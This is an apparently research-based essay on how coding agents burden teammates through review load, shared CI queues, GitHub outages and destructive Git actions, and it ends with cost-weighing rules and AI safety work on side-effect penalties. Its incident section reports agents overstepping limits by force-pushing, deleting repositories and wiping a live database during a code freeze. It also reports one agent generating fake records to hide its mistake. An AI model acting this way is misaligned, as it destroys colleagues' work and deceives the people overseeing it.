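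A gate based on size could also hold up necessary large changes. Dao and colleagues suggest exceptions for PRs linked to an issue, so that the project has at least asked for the work. They found that agents were less likely to abandon a PR if its description included a plan, though this may only be because operators who ask for plans also stay to answer questions.

Several papers, including *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite a finding that people go through 11.8% more review rounds for AI-written code. The figure comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation is a thread of comments attached to particular lines of code, and a "round" is one comment. When people reviewed human-written code, threads averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase brings the average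 to about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment for every five threads.

The comment count for each thread includes the author's replies. An agent may answer every remark, while a person might fix the problem without replying, so threads could grow without the reviewer writing any more. Only 6,519 threads involved people reviewing agents' code, compared with 116,874 for human code. Some agents do waste reviewers' time, though. In one 16-comment thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work to a separate PR. The agent offered to create one, then explained that it couldn't, and the reviewer told it to stop offering to do things it couldn't do.

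Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agent PRs in the popular subset of AIDev. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI, which leaves 15.9% with visible human involvement. These figures can't account for people who read a change and merged it without commenting.

When Duma and colleagues compared agent and human PRs in the same repositories, they found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent PRs and 30.8% of human PRs. Much of the low overall figure therefore comes from where agents work, perhaps in projects run by one or two people who seldom review anything formally.

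About 26% of people's comments on agent PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human PRs. People also wrote fewer comments on agent PRs, with 0.66 per PR compared with 0.79 on human PRs, by the paper's totals. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents' code takes longer discussions, although the paper doesn't adjust for the size of the changes, and Zhong and colleagues looked only at threads that people had already started.

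*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that whether a PR gets reviewed depends more on how many PRs the person submits than on whether AI wrote it. The paper covers 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of PRs with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written PRs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents.

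Agents can create work for their teammates even when the review rate is low. If contributors submit three times as many PRs and the reviewers' hours stay the same, either the PRs wait longer or each one gets less attention. The second outcome looks like a saving in review records because nobody spent time on those PRs, but the extra work comes later, when a colleague has to find a bug that a reviewer would have noticed.

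### What reviewers consider fair

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers about these burdens. They emailed people who had commented on agent PRs in AIDev projects, contacted developers from 182 other established projects and advertised on LinkedIn. They kept the 239 of 261 respondents who had consented and answered at least half the questions. Nearly four in five had reviewed ten or more AI-written PRs.

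Only 19.2% of respondents said they applied the same entry criteria to every PR regardless of who wrote it. Two-thirds wanted an AI-written PR to pass its tests before they looked at it, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, generic description (64.9%), followed by a very large change that hadn't been split up and missing tests for new behaviour (51.0% each). An agent or its operator can fix all of these problems before requesting a review.

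Reviewers were also asked when they felt a stronger obligation to treat someone fairly or carefully. Of 129 usable answers, 58.9% mentioned that the person had made a visible effort, was a newcomer or wanted to learn, and 48.8% mentioned thoughtful communication. Many reviewers said they give detailed feedback in return for the work people have put in themselves. When a PR looked like prompt output that nobody had examined, they did the minimum to check that it was safe, or declined to review it.

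An hour spent teaching a newcomer may help them make fewer mistakes next month, but an agent may repeat a mistake in its next session unless someone records the lesson. One respondent's team updates its agents' instruction files whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change, so that later sessions can benefit from the reviewer's effort.

In about 15% of the answers, respondents took the opposite view, that every PR should meet the same standard however it was produced. On this view, a correct fix is worth the same to users whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a newcomer who used an agent carefully shouldn't be penalized for someone else's carelessness. But several of these respondents still expected a person to understand the change and take responsibility for it. Both camps would accept a well-tested AI change with a responsible owner.

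Reviewers also said they preferred to give newcomers a chance. If a PR looked like a newcomer's careless AI submission, 55.6% would ask the contributor to show that they understood it, and only 12.6% would close a PR that seemed to be unedited AI output. Many projects' written rules are harsher. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that people may describe themselves as more patient than they are, and the questions mentioned low-effort AI work, which may have encouraged complaints. The answers are better evidence of what reviewers value than of how they behave when they are busy.

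### Whether automated reviewers save people time

If agents can write code faster than people can review it, a team could have other agents review it. An automated reviewer doesn't tire and can respond within minutes. Whether it saves people time depends on how many of its comments are worth reading and who has to read them.

Zhong and colleagues counted 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 25,673 from people. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones, or about 14,500 from each group. They did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions and 11,000 human ones. On average, developers had to deal with about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted.

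An unadopted suggestion can still be useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a response. Developers had fixed the problem in a different way in 24.0% of cases, 28.7% of the suggestions were wrong, and 16.4% were unnecessary. A wrong suggestion can take longer to handle than a useful one, because the developer has to establish that it is wrong before ignoring it.

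In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,416 comments by automated reviewers on 4,532 agent PRs. PRs with more of these comments took longer to merge (correlation 0.19), and their comments were less relevant on average (correlation −0.2). Fatima and colleagues attribute the delays to the volume of comments, but the correlations are weak, and larger PRs probably attract more comments and take longer to merge anyway.

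Other studies measured reviewers' time more directly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and finished no sooner. It also cites a study of 4,335 industry PRs, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but PRs took longer to close on average. The extra time may have been worthwhile if the comments improved the code.

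AI reviewers and people notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same PRs, along with many that they hadn't. According to Zhong and colleagues, people often ask why a change is necessary or point to another part of the project, while over 95% of AI comments propose improvements or report defects. An AI reviewer is a useful addition because it finds different problems, but a person still has to review the PR.

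Current models are probably better reviewers than these results suggest, since much of the data comes from 2025 or earlier. More capable models should make fewer wrong suggestions, but they still can't look up plans that nobody wrote down. An agent that reviews its own code may also well repeat any misunderstanding of the task it had when it wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 threads in which an AI reviewer commented on an agent's code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code.

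Automated review is most likely to save people time if it happens before a human review is requested. The coding agent can deal with the automated comments and fix what is wrong first, so that no person has to read through six suggestions to find a good one. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents described running an AI model first to catch common problems, which leaves people free to think about design. Each round of fixes may start another pipeline run, so on a busy queue the agent should push all its fixes together.

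## What incident reports show

An incident report describes what went wrong, whom it affected, what caused it and how people repaired it. Large companies publish formal reports, and individual developers give similar accounts in blog posts and forum complaints. Developers rarely write anything down when an agent delays them ten minutes in a queue, so these accounts mostly cover more serious problems, such as a lost branch or a stopped service.

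A report that mentions coding agents may support any of three claims:

- Agents added load. Their pushes, PRs and test runs used up capacity until something failed. To establish this, someone has to know how much of the traffic came from agents and whether the system would have coped without it.
- An agent's action did the damage, for example by deleting files or overwriting a branch. A log of the agent's commands can usually settle this.
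- Agents were merely present. They were using a system when it failed for some other reason, and may have lost work along with everyone else.

### GitHub's two failures in late April

GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its current scale. In an April 2026 post, Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, said the main driver was the rapid growth of agent workflows since December 2025. He also apologized in the post for two recent failures, but load from agents doesn't explain either of them well.

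The first incident began on 23 April and affected 2,092 PRs in 658 repositories. In GitHub's merge queue, later merges reversed changes from earlier ones, but only when the queue squash-merged several PRs as a group. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the faulty merges occurred over about four and a half hours.

The cause was a mistake in GitHub's own software. According to the company's explanation, quoted in The Stack, new code had changed how the queue worked out the starting point for a merge. GitHub had meant to keep this code switched off until it released a new feature, but the switch didn't cover every case. Automated monitoring missed the problem because merges were still completing, and GitHub learned of it from customers.

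Agents presumably wrote some of the affected PRs, but the queue would have damaged them whoever had written them. Agents may have made the fault more widespread, since a busier queue is more likely to merge PRs in groups. GitHub hasn't published figures that would test this. Customers had to do the repair work because GitHub couldn't safely fix every repository automatically. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that they had to go through their history by hand, revert the faulty commits and reapply the lost changes one at a time.

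The second failure, on 27 April, made issues and PRs seem to vanish from GitHub's website because the search system behind those pages was overloaded. Fedorov wrote that the likely cause was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In its later report for the month, GitHub (2026) described anonymous scraping (automated copying of pages) from more than 600,000 internet addresses, designed to avoid GitHub's limits. The scraping made up 30% of the day's search traffic, concentrated within four hours. Nothing in GitHub's account links it to coding agents.

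### The causes of 38 incidents

GitHub's monthly availability reports for April to August describe 38 incidents. The table sorts them by cause, which requires some judgment because many had more than one. An incident is in the first column if ordinary traffic or a shortage of capacity contributed to it, even if a change by GitHub triggered it.

| Month | Ordinary traffic or capacity | Abusive anonymous traffic | GitHub's own changes, bugs and maintenance | Upstream services | Total |
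|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| May | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| June | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| July | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| August | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 22 | 6 | 38 |

GitHub doesn't attribute any of the 38 incidents to a coding agent. More than half came from its own changes, bugs and maintenance. On 26 May, for example, an automated review of accounts suspended the one GitHub Actions uses to sign in, and no new pipeline run could start for an hour and a half. GitHub has since exempted such accounts (GitHub, 2026). On 24 July, engineers cancelled a database job without realising that this would delete a table. According to GitHub (2026), the deletion blocked about 114,000 attempts to open a PR. A developer whose tests won't start or whose PR won't open could easily blame heavy agent traffic.

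Some incidents delayed the agents themselves. On 9 April, a bug applied one customer's rate limit to every customer of GitHub's coding agent. It delayed about 84% of requests for new sessions, and waits reached 54 minutes, compared with the normal 15 to 40 seconds.

Several incidents occurred when a change or fault coincided with high traffic. On 4 May, a database update ran for hours without trouble until traffic rose towards its weekly peak, and the two together used up the available connections. On 25 June, a traffic spike coincided with a fault in the software that runs GitHub's virtual machines (GitHub, 2026). Lower traffic might have prevented both incidents, but so might running the update at a quieter time in the first case and working virtual machine software in the second.

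The August incident is better evidence that load was the problem. On 6 August, a routine software update briefly took some servers out of use, and the remaining ones couldn't handle the work. GitHub reversed the update to check whether its contents were at fault, but they weren't, and the servers had been running too close to their limits (GitHub, 2026). Recovery took more than ten hours, partly because a bug gave runners jobs that GitHub had already withdrawn, and the runners kept retrying them instead of starting valid ones.

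On 17 August, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to expand with it. The outage lasted nearly eight hours. ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* attributes it to a bad setting, while GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* calls it a capacity failure and says that no code or configuration change caused it. Both accounts could be right, because GitHub's repairs include correcting its rules for adding capacity automatically. The setting may have been wrong for a long time and only mattered once traffic grew enough.

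On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database used by GitHub Actions. GitHub said its shared systems had not kept up with the growth of Actions. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (2026) identifies seven contributing factors in the company's first write-up, including limits on incoming work that were about 10% too high to protect the database. GitHub was already installing improvements to that part of Actions and expected to finish within a day.

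Rapid growth makes failures like these more likely because it leaves little time to respond. Monthly commits on GitHub roughly doubled between April and August. If the load on a component doubles every four months, a component with room for 10% more load reaches its limit in about 17 days.

In its May report, GitHub attributes much of its traffic growth to AI-assisted and agent-driven development, so agents probably contributed to the August failures, though it is harder to say how much. Gergely points out that GitHub's load had grown only about 3.5-fold in the two years to April, that Google had been preparing for ten times as much code since at least mid-2025, and that competing hosts such as GitLab presumably faced similar growth with fewer outages. GitHub was also moving to new data centres at the time. Gergely acknowledges that GitHub stores much more complicated data than many of the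 other services.

With less agent traffic, GitHub would have reached its limits later, but it would presumably also have bought less capacity. The best explanation for the August failures is therefore the combination of growing load from agents and GitHub's slow response. No individual agent could have prevented the failures by skipping a push, and only GitHub could make the useful decisions about capacity and limits.

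GitHub's incidents in the autumn also had a mix of causes. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), which copies GitHub's status updates, records delays to pull requests on 21 October after load on an internal messaging system increased. Six days later, some apps couldn't sign in because engineers moved a database table while a cleanup job was deleting 59 million records from it.

### When an agent did the damage

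Whether an agent's own action did the damage is easier to check in a single repository. The most detailed account comes from a developer writing for the software company Karakun (2026), who was using Claude Code on personal projects. The developer asked for a script to tidy a build configuration file. The agent wrote one, but when it tested the script, it loaded it in a way that also ran it. The script copied two repositories, broke the configuration file in both and pushed the result to their main branches.

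The attempted repair did far more damage. To save time and space, the agent had downloaded only the latest commit of each repository. Git treats the oldest commit it has as the one that created every file, so undoing that commit meant deleting everything. The agent committed and pushed the deletions without checking the list of changes, which removed 151 files from one project and 723 from the other. One of the pushes also started an update of a live website, which stayed up only because the empty project couldn't be built.

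The agent then downloaded the full histories, restored both projects and told the developer what had happened. It could do all this because it used the developer's credentials, and the developer had left the main branches unprotected for convenience. A classifier that checked each command for danger had allowed them all because each one looked ordinary. Nobody else worked on these projects, but on a team, anyone who updated their copy before the repair would have found it empty.

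About two weeks later, in another repository, Git rejected the agent's push because the server's branch might have changed. The agent immediately tried again with a plain force push. The push overwrote only the agent's own earlier commit, but the agent hadn't checked that first.

In *Cursor deleted my project all scripts without any alert*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking the agent to push a finished project to GitHub. When the push failed, the agent force-pushed to the main branch, and the user found no files there afterwards. The user hadn't properly checked the agent's command because they had only asked for a push. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the force push or something earlier removed the files.

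Agents can also damage the local records that make recovery possible. In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in less than two minutes. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French news article, the agent had written a cleanup script that didn't correctly recognise certain symbolic links, which point to files or folders elsewhere. The script also damaged the project's local Git data, so the developer couldn't rely on Git's log to find lost commits. People then argued about who was responsible. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has the subheading "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", slang for someone who took a foolish risk and suffered the consequences.

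*When an Agent Deletes Itself* describes another case, in which an agent pushed a destructive commit to a shared branch. A human colleague, Erik, reset the branch to a good version. But the agent's local copy still contained the bad commit, and its next session had no information about the reset, so it could push that commit again and leave Erik to repeat the repair. A teammate who misses a force push can make the same mistake, but a person would probably remember that someone had just repaired the branch.

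The best-known case happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the system. The Stack reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway and generated fake user records that hid the mistake. In April 2026, Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that an agent in Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds, but wrongly said that Anthropic operates Cursor. Losing a database can be worse than losing a branch, because every developer who has cloned a repository has a copy of its history, while a database may have no copy unless someone has arranged backups.

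In some cases it isn't clear that the agent did anything. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor's staff asked for Git's logs and asked whether the user had dismissed a warning about overwriting changes and chosen not to see it again. The editor may therefore have run the commands without the model choosing to, in which case teaching the model to be more careful would not have helped. The work may also have been recoverable, because `git stash` normally saves a copy of edited files.

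*The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* treats a similar report, in which a coding tool repeatedly reset a project and erased uncommitted edits, as an established bug, but other developers were less sure. The evidence included a check, repeated every tenth of a second, for running Git commands, which could miss a command that started and finished between checks.

### What the cases have in common

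Broad permissions made several of these cases possible. An agent that can't push to the main branch can't empty it, however badly it misjudges a command. This is true regardless of the number of cases, and counting them would be a poor way to show it. If 90% of all agents have such access, about 90% of the agents in incident reports will have it too, even if it doesn't make incidents more likely.

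Several agents did their worst damage while cleaning up or fixing something. Karakun's agent broke a configuration file, then emptied two projects while trying to undo the mistake. The Windows agent did its damage with a script meant to remove unneeded files. Repairs are risky because the repository is already in an unusual state and the commands that undo work can often destroy it too. An agent may also rush if it treats the broken state as an emergency.

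Two of the agents responded to a rejected push by forcing it. They could most easily have avoided harm right after the rejection, because Git had left the server unchanged and they still had time to check what was on it.

Unclear instructions were only part of the problem. The Cursor user asked for a push without saying what to do if it failed, and a more careful request might have helped. But a code freeze is a clear instruction. The request to Karakun's agent didn't mention pushing, and neither the operator nor the agent foresaw what a test would do.

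Human and automatic review of commands also gave less protection than it seemed to. The Cursor user had a chance to read the command but didn't look closely, and an automatic check in Karakun's case considered commands one at a time, although the danger came from their combined effect. Backups mattered more, and Karakun's developer lost no data because full copies of both histories still existed.

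People cause the same kinds of damage. In *main branch history overwritten* (2024), contributors to a project on GitHub found that a series of merged PRs had disappeared from its main branch. A maintainer responded by restricting force pushes, and nobody in the discussion mentions an agent. The cases above show that agents can do this sort of damage, but not that they do it more often than people.

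### What incident reports leave out

Most of the problems that agents cause for teammates never appear in an incident report. If an agent fills all of an account's job slots, a colleague may wait an hour, but GitHub has nothing to report because its service is working as designed. Nobody publishes a report about a vague PR that took an afternoon to review. Slow queues and tired reviewers may do teams far more harm in total than deleted files, but researchers who judged agents only by incident reports would conclude that deleted files are the main danger.

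Even outage counts differ by source. GitHub's monthly reports describe five incidents in August, while Pingoru recorded 27 from the company's status page. For April to August, the totals are 38 and 127. GitHub's April report leaves the merge queue fault out of its ten incidents, although its introduction mentions the earlier post about it. Gergely quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the software company HashiCorp, who kept a journal for a month and put an X on each day when a GitHub outage had interfered with his work: "Almost every day has an X."

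The people who write incident reports also choose what to compare the damage with. GitHub's chief operating officer gave an early estimate that the merge queue fault had affected 2,804 of the more than four million PRs merged that day, or about 0.07%. Can Duruk, an engineer at one of the affected companies, called this "a huge denominator to make the impact appear small". Most of those four million PRs were never at risk, because the fault required a merge queue, squashing and a group of several PRs. The fault must have damaged a larger share of the PRs that were at risk, but GitHub hasn't said how many were.

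An agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence about the cause. The headlines about the deleted Windows project and the nine-second database deletion both mention that the agent apologised, but an apology doesn't explain what happened. Karakun's agent reported its mistake promptly but missed the website deployment, and Replit's agent produced false records. Git's history and the command log are more reliable, provided the agent can't alter them.

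These reports are least useful for estimating how often agents cause serious damage, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. If one in a million of September's 110 million agent-drafted PRs had involved serious damage, there would have been 110 cases that month, far more than the handful described here. Serious damage could therefore be very rare per task and still happen several times a day.

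Repeating a task is a better way to estimate the risk. Karakun's developer recreated the original assignment in disposable repositories and ran it five times with no special rules, and the agent avoided the original mistake every time. That is encouraging, but an agent that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of five clean runs. It would take hundreds of clean runs to show that the mistake is rare.

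## How an agent can weigh shared costs before acting

A coding agent can't run hundreds of trials before it decides whether to push a commit or tidy a folder, so it has to act on rough estimates. These are good enough for most actions, because a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes, but actions that could destroy a colleague's work need a stricter test.

### A rule for ordinary actions

For each action open to it, the agent can estimate a net benefit:

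net benefit = *V* − (*M* + *D* + *pR* + *H*)

Here *V* is the value of the expected result, *M* is the money spent, *D* is the total delay to everyone, and *H* is the attention people have to give. The remaining term is the chance *p* that someone will have to repair something, multiplied by the cost *R* of the repair. The costs include those that fall on teammates. All terms must be in the same unit, such as minutes of a developer's time. The agent should choose the action with the highest net benefit, or do nothing if every option has a negative net benefit.

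An agent should compare an action with its alternatives as well as check that it is worthwhile. Suppose a bug fix is worth 60 minutes to the team, and pushing it untested would take 25 minutes of colleagues' time, for a net benefit of 35 minutes. If five minutes of testing on the agent's own machine would reduce the 25 minutes to ten, the net benefit rises to 45 minutes. An agent that considered only pushing the fix untested would approve it and leave the team ten minutes worse off than necessary.

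### A pipeline run as a purchase of information

A pipeline run uses shared build capacity to give the agent information, but doesn't improve the code. That information is almost useless if the agent is going to push another edit in five minutes whatever the result.

Suppose a task takes six edits, and each push triggers a full run that uses 40 minutes of machine time on the shared build system. An agent that pushes after every edit uses 6 × 40 = 240 minutes. Another agent delivers the same fix but tests each edit on its own machine and pushes once at the end. If there is a 30% chance that it needs one more run, it uses 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 52 minutes on average.

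The 188 runner-minutes saved are worth only $1.13 at GitHub's two-core Linux rate, or $11.66 on a Mac. The delay to colleagues can matter far more. On a pool of ten runners busy 80% of the time, the earlier queueing estimates imply that 188 minutes of extra jobs would make colleagues wait about five hours in total.

The result doesn't depend much on the 30% figure. If each run after a single push has the same chance *q* of failing and requiring another, the agent needs 1/(1 − *q*) runs on average. The two approaches use equal machine time only when *q* reaches 83%, which would mean the local tests were nearly useless.

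An early test run is sometimes worth the extra runner time. Suppose an agent has six edits to make and each run takes 40 runner-minutes. The first edit relies on a feature that may behave differently on a Mac, and the agent has only a Linux machine. If that edit fails on a Mac, the agent will have to redo the other five, and the operator will wait an extra hour. If the chance of failure is *p*, testing only at the end uses an average of 40 + 40*p* runner-minutes, while testing after the first edit and again at the end uses 80. The early run therefore adds an average of 40(1 − *p*) runner-minutes and saves the operator an average of 60*p* minutes of waiting.

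Whether the early run is worthwhile depends on how busy the machines are. If a runner-minute takes a minute of other people's time, the early run is worthwhile when *p* is above 40%. That threshold falls to about 6% if the machines are nearly idle and a runner-minute takes only a tenth of a minute of people's time. It rises to 77% if the queue is so long that each runner-minute adds five minutes of waiting.

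The agent may also be able to run the Mac job alone. If that job takes eight of the pipeline's 40 minutes, checking early uses less machine time than waiting whenever the chance of failure is above 20%, and it still saves the operator time. An agent should look for a smaller check like this before deciding whether to run the whole pipeline.

Some evidence suggests that agents run tests more often than they need to. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs. They then gave three agents the same 200 bugs with different limits on running code. Claude Code fixed 64% with no limit and 63% when it couldn't run the project's tests at all. The ban cut its token use by 56% and its working time by 48%. Across the two commercial agents, the difference in success between these two conditions averaged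 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

These results don't justify skipping the shared pipeline. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed fixes had passed the checks the agents chose to run. An agent that misunderstands a bug can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding. The project's own tests, which other people wrote, are more likely to reveal it, so one full run at the end can be more useful than eight private ones. The models in the experiment are also about a year old, and the bugs came from well-known Python projects, where the agents often needed only a single edit.

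### What an agent can look up and what it has to estimate

Much of the information an agent needs to weigh shared costs is in the repository and on the platform that hosts it, but the agent has to guess the rest.

| Cost or benefit | What the agent can look up | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to teammates | Jobs waiting and running; length of past runs | How fast the queue will grow; which waiting jobs are urgent |
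| Usefulness of a run | Which checks a push starts; recent failures of the same test | The chance of a failure that only the shared machines would reveal |
| Risk of repairs | Who has committed to a branch; open PRs that depend on it | Work on a colleague's laptop that she hasn't pushed |
| Reviewers' attention | PRs already waiting for the same reviewer | How long this one will take her |

The estimates can be rough. In the six-edit example, pushing once is better whether a runner-minute costs a cent or a dollar. The agent needs a better estimate only when different plausible values would lead to different choices, as with the Mac test.

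Job history is often more useful than queue length. If the same test has failed on three unrelated PRs today, an agent will probably learn nothing new by rerunning its own PR. Queue length also goes out of date as soon as someone else acts on it. Twenty copies of an agent may all see a free runner and push at once, so an operator with many agents should stagger their start times.

Tools can carry labels that describe their effects. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether an agent can safely call it twice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are advisory under the standard. An agent can use them as evidence of what a tool does, but the tool's author may have labelled it wrongly.

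Agents seem able to use information about costs. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested a coding agent with a limited number of tool calls. With a budget of 50 calls and a counter showing how many remained, the agent solved more tasks and used 9.9% fewer calls than it did with a budget of 60 and no counter. Both budgets covered only the agent's own work, but an operator could show an agent the team's remaining runner minutes in the same way.

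### When an average isn't enough

Suppose an agent finds a branch that nobody has touched for three months. Deleting it would save the team 30 minutes of confusion over the next year, but the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the branch holds the only copy of 40 hours of a colleague's work. The expected loss is 24 minutes, so deletion looks six minutes better on average than leaving the branch alone.

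If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is 48 minutes and deletion is a mistake. The agent has almost no way to tell 1% from 2%, and the first sign of an error would be the loss of a week's work. Deletion would also save everyone on the team a minute or two at the risk that one person, who never agreed to it, could lose a week.

The agent can avoid the gamble by putting a tag, a permanent label, on the branch's last commit before deleting the branch. Anyone can then restore it in a minute. For actions that could destroy something, the agent should therefore make two checks before it compares average costs:

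- **Permission.** Has someone who is entitled to decide agreed to this effect? A password that works isn't permission, and an instruction to "clean up" may not cover a colleague's files.
- **Recoverability.** Is there a copy that the agent has checked, and can the person who would need it restore it in a reasonable time?

If the agent has both permission and a copy, it can go back to weighing costs. If it has permission but no copy, it should make one, or confirm that the person giving permission knows the loss would be permanent. If it has a copy but no permission, it should still ask, because someone else would have to restore what was lost. If it has neither, it should leave the thing alone and report it.

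*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) separates Git commands that discard local work from similar ones that keep it. For example, `git stash drop` deletes the copy that `git stash` saved, and `git reset --soft` keeps the edits that `git reset --hard` would erase. An agent can first run `git clean -n` to list the files that `git clean -f` would delete, a check that takes almost no time.

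Banning every action that could lose data would be too strict. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) found 166.7 million force pushes in 19.9 million repositories, and branches with at least one averaged 6.6. Most developers who force-push this often are presumably tidying their own branches. Before force-pushing, the agent needs to know whose branch it is and whether the old commits still exist somewhere.

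Requiring confirmation for anything other people can see is also too cautious. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions let it edit files and run tests freely but require it to ask before a force push, a change to the CI pipeline, or even an ordinary push. An ordinary push to the agent's own branch is easy to reverse, and the operator has usually approved it by assigning the task, so the agent can apply the average-cost rule instead of asking.

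### Why training for task success leaves these costs out

Developers train many coding agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *OpenAI's Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes training the first Codex model to run tests repeatedly until they pass, and *OpenAI's Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the same aim for its successor. Codex can run on a user's own machine or in the cloud, where each agent gets its own container. No teammates share that container or queue for it, so an agent can run the tests forty times there without delaying anyone.

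If the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they don't, an agent that succeeds after two runs gets the same reward as one that succeeds after forty, so training doesn't favour using fewer runs. If the 38 extra runs raise the chance of success by even one percentage point, training will favour making them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning by Amodei and colleagues that a narrow objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

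AI companies can include costs in the reward, but they are most likely to include the ones they can measure and have to pay. *SCATE* (2026) trains a supervisor that decides how much effort a coding agent should put into writing tests and can tell the agent to stop. Its reward rises with the share of code the tests cover, falls with the price of the tokens, and drops by 0.5 for an attempt that adds no coverage. A developer could penalize queueing in the same way, but would first have to build a training environment with a shared queue and other users.

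### Penalties for side effects

Since at least the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have worked on the more general approach of penalising an agent for changing anything beyond its task, mostly with much more powerful systems in mind. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed that an AI should maximise *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact matters. One of their measures of impact compares the world with one in which nobody had switched the AI on, using millions or billions of unrelated facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

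*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used small simulated worlds to show that penalizing an agent for side effects can create strange incentives, depending on what the outcome is compared with. In one, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A coding agent with the same kind of penalty might fix a bug, collect its reward and revert the fix.

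Comparing the world with how it was when the agent started creates a different problem, because the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make and so has a reason to stop them. In a repository, it might try to prevent a colleague from deleting her own branch. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

They also propose a way to measure the damage, called relative reachability. For each possible state of the world *s*, let *r*(*s*) be how easily the agent can reach it after acting, and *r*′(*s*) how easily it could have reached it by doing nothing instead. If there are *N* possible states, the damage is

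*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*r*′(*s*) − *r*(*s*), 0)

and the agent's reward falls by β*d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A state that the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0. Between these, reachability can shrink by a fixed factor for each step the agent needs.

To test the formula on a force push, suppose a branch has only two possible states, with or without a colleague's commit D, and a state's reachability shrinks by 1% for each minute needed to reach it. Before the push, the branch contains D. If the push destroys the only copy, the reachability of the state with D falls from 1 to 0, so *d* = (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. If a copy survives and restoring it takes 30 minutes, that state's reachability falls only to 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, and *d* is 0.13. The measure correctly ranks permanent loss as much worse than a repair.

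Now suppose the agent starts a needless ten-minute run on the team's only runner, which can be free or busy. The runner won't be free again for ten minutes, so the reachability of the free state falls to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and *d* is about 0.05. If the agent can cancel the run, *d* is close to zero, even if it never does. Without the 1% reduction per minute, *d* is exactly zero, because the run makes nothing permanently unreachable.

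The larger problem is that relative reachability measures what the agent can still bring about, not how long other people wait. So *d* is the same at three in the morning, when nobody needs the runner, as on a release day with twelve people in the queue. Similarly, if the agent has a private copy of D, it can easily restore the commit, so the penalty for the force push is small even if the colleague doesn't know the copy exists.

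Turner and colleagues give the agent extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Even randomly chosen goals worked in their simulated worlds, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, partly because an agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to keep working. This might discourage a coding agent from giving itself write access that it doesn't need. But the penalty is based on the agent's own abilities, so it doesn't directly count the time a colleague spends waiting.

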